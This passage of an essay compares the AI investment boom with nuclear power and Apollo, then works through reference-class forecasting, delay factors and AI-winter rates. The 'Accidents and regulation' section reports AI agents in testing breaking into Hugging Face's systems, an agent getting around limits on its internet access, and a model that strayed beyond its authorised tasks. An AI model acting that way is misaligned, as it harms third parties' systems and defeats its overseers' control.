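American reactors became several times more expensive as builders gained experience, whereas the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen very fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of using the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell by more than 99%, from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

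The costs moved in opposite directions because the two industries apply improvements differently. A reactor builder had to apply each improvement one site at a time, under rules that might change before the plant was finished. An AI company that finds a more efficient method can copy the new program to all its computers within days. AI costs also fall because researchers can train a small model to imitate a large one, chips improve every year or two, and rival companies copy each other's methods.

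Bills can rise even when the price per token falls. Users mostly want the newest models, which cost more to train, and agents process far more text per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 90% and a customer uses 30 times as many tokens, the bill triples.

Low prices are a problem for investors because a company that borrowed to build a leading model may have only months before rivals offer a similar one for less. In July 2026, technology shares fell after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its cheaper Kimi K3 model, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). These investors sold because AI was getting cheaper, unlike the utilities, which stopped ordering reactors partly because of rising costs.

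### The sell-off of November 2026

The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell. According to Croucher, it lost 10% in the week of Anthropic's listing, its worst week since 2020. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Nasdaq-100, which covers the Nasdaq's largest companies, was briefly 20% below its peak, and an index of chip makers was 43% below its June record. Anthropic's shares traded 11% below the price at which the company had sold them six days earlier. Prices recovered much of the day's loss by the close.

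Lenders were more consistently worried than shareholders. CoreWeave borrows heavily to rent out AI chips. By late November, bonds it had sold in April were worth about 72 cents on the dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing*. Their yield was almost 18%, according to CNA. American interest rates were also rising, as they did when the reactor boom ended.

High interest rates raise the cost of building a data centre less than they raised the cost of building a reactor, because a data centre takes less time to build. By the formula for interest on a reactor, borrowing at 18% adds about 20% to the cost of a data centre that takes two years to build, while borrowing at 12% more than doubles the cost of a twelve-year project.

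A crash in AI shares could cut investment severely without reducing the use of AI. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years, takes in $2.5 billion a year and costs $1 billion a year to run. Over its life it earns $7.5 billion after running costs, so its owner loses money and nobody should build another. But closing it would give up the $1.5 billion it earns each year after running costs. If the owner goes bankrupt, a buyer who pays $5 billion can lower its prices and still make a profit. The same happened to much of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom, which eventually came into use although many of the companies that laid it failed. AI chips become obsolete far sooner than fibre, so an overbuilt AI industry would leave less usable equipment behind.

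A financial crash now might slow gains in AI capability more than it reduced the use of AI. Companies could go on selling existing models for years, but they train better ones on new and larger data centres. The crash could therefore slow AI while its methods were still improving, unlike the cuts of the 1970s.

### Shortages of electricity and memory

For now, data centre builders have trouble buying all they want. Investing News Network reports that a shortage of electricity for new data centres made the expansion slower and more expensive in 2026. Delays are costly because a chip with a useful life of five years loses a fifth of its earning time if it sits without power for a year.

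Memory is scarce as well. AI processors need stacks of very fast memory beside them, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of it. In December 2025 Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers. According to Hindustan Times, some analysts attribute a third of the profit growth at America's 500 leading listed companies in the third quarter of 2026 to Nvidia and Micron.

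In 1975, American utilities had more generating capacity on order than they needed, whereas AI companies now face a shortage that limits their computing power. This shortage could quickly become a surplus if suppliers expand just before their customers cut back. Until then, it delays predicted advances that depend on more computing power and limits how fast companies can overbuild.

### Accidents and regulation

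In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. It also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, which according to Reuters had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

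Investment kept growing through these events. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders invested 22% more in the third quarter, when the break-in happened, than in the second. Three Mile Island is a poor guide to how a serious accident affects an expanding industry, because reactor orders had already largely stopped. OpenAI also chose to make its pauses and could reverse them within weeks, whereas the nuclear regulator shut reactors until their owners had met new rules.

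In mid-November a series of failures hit American air traffic control, several banks, Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency. About 12,000 flights were cancelled on one Friday (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). Officials denied that it was a cyberattack. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) traces some of the failures to hurried repairs of security flaws that AI had found. If that is right, AI contributed to the outages without malfunctioning. Experts quoted in *‘It’s not fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) wanted an investigation, and Herbert Lin of Stanford thought a common cause very unlikely but could not rule it out.

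New AI laws are much less demanding than nuclear licensing. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, but in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to obtain a licence before it trains a model, so they can't hold up a half-finished project the way licensing held up reactors.

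Rules on where companies may build are closer to the nuclear case. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that share prices fell sharply after voters in November's congressional elections backed limits on data centres. Local opponents of a data centre can object to its power lines, water use and noise, and delay adds to its costs. Croucher cites research which found that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses, so opponents have a financial grievance that most neighbours of a reactor lacked.

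### Buyers, rivals and voters

Unlike Apollo, which depended on one government, AI has millions of paying users and several large investors, so no single decision could end it. But its funding is still concentrated. Four companies account for most of the data center construction, rent much of the new capacity to a few AI developers, and own shares in some of those developers. If lenders lost confidence in one of these companies, the others would probably have to pay more to borrow too.

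American rivalry with China over AI resembles the contest that made Apollo possible. According to Hatz, most researchers avoid calling the competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general technology and not a weapon. Some compare it instead with the space race, in which prestige mattered. The race to the Moon ended in July 1969, but AI has no agreed endpoint, so the rivalry could sustain government support for much longer. It could also weaken if the two governments reached an agreement. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel to China for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI.

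President Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

Some of the calls for a slower pace come from the AI industry itself, which has no parallel in the histories of reactors or Apollo. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time for safety research. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should control the pace. AI and chip shares fell around the world, but Investing News Network reported that chip shares recovered within about a week. Investors apparently did not expect much of a slowdown.

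Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On the day Anthropic listed, its CEO, Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to make its systems safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If developers did slow down together, many forecasts that name a date would fail, for a reason unlike any that stopped AI in the 1960s.

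In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Public doubts did not stop Apollo, and AI companies do not need voters to approve their budgets, but local politicians can refuse them the land, electricity and building permits they need.

This unease gained some political power in the elections of November 2026. The Democrats, many of whom are sceptical of data centres, made large gains. The Korea Times writes that AI "arguably" helped them, although voters were also unhappy about inflation. Opposition to data centres may matter more than general opinion about AI, because households that blame data centres for their electricity bills have a reason to vote on the issue.

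## How much to discount an AI forecast because of past reversals

People who distrust today's AI forecasts often argue from history. In 2016 Muehlhauser set out to test the view that people have overhyped AI so often that current projections are probably too optimistic as well. With nuclear power and space travel added, the argument has three premises:

1. Confident forecasts for nuclear power, space travel and early AI were far too optimistic.
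2. Today's AI forecasts belong to the same reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one.
3. A forecaster should correct a forecast by the typical error of its class.

If all three are true, readers should discount today's AI forecasts. The argument doesn't establish by how much, because it is consistent with a delay of either six months or fifty years.

### Whether the old forecasts were far too optimistic

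Strong evidence supports the first premise. American nuclear capacity in 2000 was less than an eighth of the 1972 forecast, the Shuttle made about 7% of its planned flights by 1990, and the machines Simon predicted, which could do any human work, had not appeared by 1980.

But critics know these cases because they went badly, and the same fields had successes, such as the Moon landing. The evidence from AI also comes from very few people. The collection of dated forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only five by the earliest AI scientists.

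A defender of the premise can set aside the famous cases and use lists of forecasts that nobody selected for failure. Long-range forecasts on those lists also did badly. Only about one in six of those that Mullins checked from the 1964 Delphi study came true near the expected date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI. In that analysis, the experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of past predictions that had failed. That is a poor sign, but a forecast made in 2015 could be right even if it gave the same twenty-year horizon as a wrong one from 1965.

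The premise is therefore true in a narrower form. When experts predicted a date for something that needed a method nobody had yet invented, the date was usually too early.

### Inside and outside views

The other two premises draw on research into how people predict. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is about the case itself, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot and style are singular information, and the sales of other novels are distributional. A forecaster who reasons from the details of the case takes what psychologists now call the inside view, and one who starts from the record of similar cases takes the outside view.

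The inside view tends to produce dates that are too early because a plan can fail in many ways. A building is finished on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. If ten such problems each have an independent 7% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is about 52%, but people who consider them one at a time tend to expect none.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) gives an example from Daniel Kahneman's experience. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members estimated that they needed 18 to 30 more months. When asked about similar projects, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

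Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution, without having to guess what will go wrong. For Britain's transport department, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi collected 172 completed road projects. They found that 80% had cost at most 32% more than budgeted. A planner who accepts a one-in-five risk of overspending should add 32% to the budget, which raises £100 million to £132 million.

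### Which class AI forecasts belong to

Every case belongs to many classes, which can give different probability estimates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem, because people construct probabilities with models and there is no single true probability for the right class to reveal. That may settle the philosophical question, but a forecaster still has to choose a class.

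The choice of comparison class can matter a great deal. About 45% of the forecasts listed in Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book came true, but about 80% of those on computers and communication did. A computer forecast from the list belongs to both classes, and anyone who prefers to judge it by the narrower one needs a reason other than the higher success rate.

According to Flyvbjerg, a reference class must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing one both an art and a science. The choice is easier in fields with plenty of data. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024), for example, used a class of 1,073 firms to forecast Amazon's sales growth. Nuclear power, space travel and early AI make a class of three, and they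 may count as fewer than two independent cases because the same war and the same inflation affected all three.

Kahneman and Tversky themselves doubted that the method could handle nuclear power. They called some predictions "essentially unique" because forecasters had almost no similar cases to learn from, and their first example was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000.

They also suggested a way round the difficulty, and it is the best defence of the second premise. Percentage cost overruns are easier to compare between unrelated inventions than the costs themselves, because an overrun depends partly on how realistic the planners were. On this view, reactor forecasts and AI forecasts are comparable because hopeful people who needed money made both. In 1982 *Fortune* described a recurring mistake in AI called the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system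 is the first step towards a practical intelligent machine.

The main objection is that today's forecasters have evidence that Simon and Minsky lacked. They can follow measured trends over several years, and most of the conditions that ended the earlier booms are absent or weaker. Investment is also far larger. Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, the project to write down everyday knowledge, received roughly $500 million over a decade, whereas large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion in AI infrastructure in a single year.

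However, almost every project looks exceptional to the people working on it. According to the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), an unbiased inside view should either match the outside view or be backed by very clear evidence for the difference. Heavy spending is not that kind of evidence. American utilities also staked large sums on their forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues note that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions. A company may also invest because it fears that a rival will succeed first.

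Forecasts from measured trends come closer to passing. A forecast that extends a series, such as the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, is most naturally compared with other forecasts from steady trends, which have a fairly good record. Human-level AI has no such series, because nobody knows what score would amount to it, so forecasts of it still partly belong with those of the 1960s. The second premise is therefore true of only some AI forecasts.

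### How far to correct towards the class

The third premise goes further than the psychologists it relies on. Kahneman and Tversky recommended moving an estimate only part of the way towards the average of its class:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. It is 0 for a forecaster with no skill and 1 for a perfect one. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor correctly picks the better seller of two books 80% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. The estimate should drop to 4,000 only if the editor has no skill.

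*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* adds that the adjustment should be largest where predictions are least reliable. That supports a large correction to forecasts of human-level AI, which nobody has a record of predicting successfully. But the size of the correction can't be calculated, because ρ is unknown for an event that has never happened.

An enthusiast might object that this method will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome, and that world-changing technologies are exceptional by definition. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others. This is a good answer for a publisher, who loses about as much from one bad guess as from another, but it is weaker where missing an exception would do far more harm than a false alarm.

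Many forecasters know this history and may already have allowed for it. In recent years, experts have often underestimated progress on benchmarks, so anyone who discounts their forecasts because of the errors of 1957 may be correcting for those errors twice.

### A delay factor

The simplest correction is to multiply the expected wait by a delay factor. The inputs here and in the next two calculations are illustrative. Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion came true after 40 years instead of ten, a delay factor of 4. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was mid-2028, a little over two years away. A delay factor of 2 moves that date to late 2030, and a factor of 4 moves it to 2035.

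Other forecasts would have given quite different factors:

| Forecast | Expected wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Delay factor | Mid-2028 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (1957) | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | Spring 2035 |
| Machine with an IQ score above 150 (1964) | 26 | 59 | 2.3 | Spring 2031 |
| People on the Moon (1961) | 8.6 | 8.2 | 0.95 | Mid-2028 |
| AI matching the best Putnam contestants (2016) | 35 | 9 | 0.26 | Late 2026 |

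The chess forecast was too optimistic by about the same factor as the Putnam forecast was too pessimistic. A critic who cites only chess and an enthusiast who cites only the Putnam make the same mistake, because the error in one forecast doesn't show how much the errors in others vary. An average over many forecasts would be better, but it has to include events that haven't happened yet. For example, fusion power was forecast to take 22 years and has already taken 62, so its factor is at least 2.8 and still rising.

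We can apply a past error to a new forecast by multiplying the predicted wait or by adding years to it. The chess forecast was wrong by a factor of 4, or 30 years, and adding 30 years to mid-2028 gives 2058. Multiplying seems more reasonable, because people who expect something soon usually have more to go on than people who expect it in decades, but three or four cases are too few to settle this.

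A constant delay factor has a consequence that anyone can check. Suppose that forecasters always state the remaining time as 1/k of its true length. Each year, their forecast date then moves later by

1 − 1/k

years. A factor of 2 implies a slip of six months a year, and a factor of 4 a slip of nine months. In a separate study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) judged from a chart of published forecasts that the median date for human-level AI had slipped by about one year per calendar year. That is even worse than a factor of 4, because the event never gets any closer. The recent pattern is the opposite. Between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, according to Sarma and colleagues. The record up to 2016 therefore supports a large delay factor, and the record since then does not.

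Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives a shorter delay than applying the full factor. Suppose the class has an average delay factor of 2, Kokotajlo's own reasoning implies a factor of 1, and ρ is 0.6. The corrected factor is then 2 + 0.6 × (1 − 2), or 1.4, which moves the forecast from mid-2028 to mid-2029. If ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8 and the forecast moves to spring 2030.

### A rate of reversal

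A second way to use the past is to count how often AI has lost its funding. Popular histories give two AI winters in the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, or about 3% a year. If r is the yearly rate, the chance of at least one winter in t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

Over five years this comes to 13%, or nearly 14% if r is treated as a separate chance in each year.

Two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely, however. A process that averages one winter every 300 years could produce two in 70 years by chance, and so could one that averages a winter every ten years. The 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.3% to 10% a year, which means a 2% to 40% chance of a winter in a five-year period.

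The number of winters is also uncertain, because Haigh disputes the first. Counting only one roughly halves both the rate, to 1.4% a year, and the five-year chance, to 7%.

The 2023 forum post's estimate, a 5% chance that worldwide AI investment would halve by 2030, is lower still. That is about 0.7% a year, half the rate from counting one past winter and a quarter of the rate from counting two. Its worldwide scope explains some of the difference, since the earlier winters were mainly American and British. The estimate also predates most of the borrowing that now worries lenders.

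Kokotajlo thinks a slump is likely if AI has not transformed the economy by about 2030. In a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, he estimated that the largest training run of 2020 cost $3–5 million and that the cost had risen about 300-fold in the five years since. Another rise of that size would bring the cost of a single run to about $500 billion in 2030, more than technology companies could afford. He expects "a bit of an AI winter" in that case, or at least slower progress, and thinks human-level AI could then take a long time.

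If he is right, a delay makes a reversal more likely, and a reversal causes further delay. Someone who applies both the delay factor and the rate of reversal to the same forecast will count part of the risk twice.

Counting booms instead of years gives a much higher chance of another winter. Suppose that AI had two booms before the present one and both ended in winters. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a few trials, adds one to the number of times something happened, adds two to the number of trials, and divides the first sum by the second. The chance that the present boom ends the same way is then (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%. If only the second boom ended in a winter, the chance is 50%. These figures are compatible with the yearly rate because they have no time limit. At 3% a year, the chance of a winter takes about 46 years to reach 75%.

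### What high hopes alone reveal

Some sceptics point to the excitement itself as a warning, because great hopes came before the failures of the past. But they also came before many successes. Suppose that high hopes precede 95% of disappointments and 90% of successes, and that without knowing about the hopes we would give a technology a 50% chance of success. By Bayes' theorem, the chance after learning of the hopes is

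(0.90 × 0.50) / (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.486

The high hopes lower the chance from 50% to about 49%, since only 51% of high hopes in this example led to disappointment. People can easily expect a larger effect if they confuse that figure with the share of disappointments that followed high hopes, which was 95%.

The starting chance matters much more. If only one ambitious technology in ten succeeds, the same calculation lowers the chance of success from 10% to 9.5%, so nearly all of the pessimism comes from the starting chance and very little from the hype. A sceptic should therefore argue about how often such technologies succeed, which again depends on the reference class.

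Hopes would be a useful warning of disappointment if they were rare before successes. To lower the chance of success from 50% to 20%, a sign has to be four times as common before disappointments as before successes. Stalled progress might be such a sign, for example if it came before 80% of disappointments and 20% of successes.

### Separate discounts for capability, cost and deployment

Forecasts of a project's cost and its use can be wrong by quite different amounts. Flyvbjerg reports that railways cost 44.7% more than forecast on average and carried 51.4% fewer passengers. That makes the construction cost per passenger about three times the forecast (1.447 divided by 0.486), although the two averages may not come from the same railways. Roads cost 20.4% more than forecast but carried 9.5% more traffic, so the cost per vehicle was only about 10% above forecast. A single discount for all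 infrastructure forecasts would be wrong for both railways and roads.

For AI capabilities, the delay factor is the most relevant of the three calculations. Recent evidence suggests that forecasts about a measured skill over the next year or two need little or no delay. Dates for human-level AI should be delayed more, because forecasters have no data series to extend and no past successes to learn from. A factor between 1 and 2 seems defensible, but the evidence cannot rule out 0.5 or 4. The rate of reversal matters less, because a 13% chance of an AI winter that delays progress by ten years adds 1.3 years to the average date and much less to the median.

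The costs of nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle are a reasonable warning about the budget for a large, complicated construction project, such as a new data centre. But the price of using a given level of AI has fallen very fast, as the price of solar power did, so reactors and the Shuttle are a bad guide to it.

Past reversals justify the largest discount for forecasts of deployment. Forecasts of nuclear capacity and the number of Shuttle flights were both wrong by a factor of eight or more, and both outcomes depended on what customers would pay for years later. The rate of reversal also applies in full to deployment forecasts, because a reversal is by definition a collapse in spending. But deployment forecasts can also be too low. At the start of 2025, forecasters expected about half the revenue that the leading AI companies were earning by the end of the year.

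The table applies an illustrative correction to one forecast of each kind. The data centre's budget is invented, and the range for buildings is the one British planners used for stations and terminals. The revenue forecast comes from Metaculus, where only nine people had answered the question by June 2026.

| Kind | Forecast | Illustrative correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Automated coder by mid-2028 | Delay factor of 1.4 | Mid-2029 |
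| Cost | A data centre for $10 billion | Add 4–51% | $10.4–15.1 billion |
| Deployment | 70% chance that the top two AI labs have annualised revenue above $1 trillion in 2030 | 13% chance of a reversal that prevents it | 61% |

The last line applies only if the nine forecasters ignored the risk of a reversal. If they allowed for it, the figure should stay at 70%.

### Why a discount can make very early dates more likely

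Past forecasts were overconfident as well as optimistic, and the two faults need different corrections. Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Weather forecasters were an exception, because they learn the next day whether they were right. Nobody has had such feedback on human-level AI. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and concluded that the readers were probably overconfident, though it was too early to score the answers.

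Kahneman and Tversky recommended widening a forecast's range as well as moving its best guess. Widening the range extends it in both directions, so it can raise the chance of a very early date even while the median moves later.

Suppose that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The chance that the wait is shorter than t years is then

Φ(ln(t/m) / s)

where m is the median wait, s measures the spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Take Kokotajlo's median wait of 2.25 years and an invented spread of 0.5, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true wait is between 1.4 and 3.7 years. A sceptic doubles the median to 4.5 years and, because past errors were so large, also doubles the spread to 1.

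| Automated coder arrives | Original forecast | Discounted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Within six months of April 2026 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Within a year | 5% | 7% |
| By the end of 2028 | 64% | 31% |
| In 2040 or later | Under 0.1% | 13% |

The sceptic now gives higher chances than Kokotajlo to the first year and to the 2040s, and a much lower chance to the years around 2028. This result depends on widening the range. Only multiplying each wait would make early arrival less likely. For example, in June 2026 Metaculus's range for its easier question about general AI ran from November 2026 to March 2032, and doubling each wait would move the early end to spring 2027.

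Disagreement among experts is another reason to forecast a wide range of dates. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay, that forecasters who give a narrow range put too little weight on the chance that equally well-informed people see things more clearly than they do, which should happen about half the time. Ord told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science was 2038, but that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

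### Preparing for an early date

A later median can leave a decision unchanged. Suppose that a precaution would prevent a loss if an automated coder arrives by the end of 2028. It is worth taking if the chance of arrival multiplied by the loss is greater than the precaution's cost. The loss has to be at least 1.6 times the cost with the original chance of 64%, and at least 3.3 times the cost with the discounted chance of 31%. The discount changes the decision only if the loss is between 1.6 and 3.3 times the cost. If the loss is 20 times the cost, the precaution is worth taking under both forecasts, and at any chance above 5%.

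Sarma and colleagues compare this with military planning, in which officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend planning for early dates and stating which events would trigger a revision, such as an AI system completing several-week software projects on its own.

Preparing for AI to arrive early can waste money and damage the credibility of those who support it. *What happens if we have another AI winter* warns that if chatbots are only slightly better by 2030, critics will dismiss the whole effort as a moral panic. A government that prepares only for 2028 may also neglect treaties and institutions that take a decade to build. Ord therefore recommends hedging against early AI while also starting the work that takes longer.

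How to divide effort between early and late dates depends partly on which work will still be useful if the date is wrong. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* expects that work aimed at early dates will mostly still help if AI arrives late, and that work aimed at late dates will help less if AI arrives early. This seems right for better computer security and tests of dangerous abilities. It is less convincing for emergency rules that a government writes in a few months, because bad rules can be hard to repeal.
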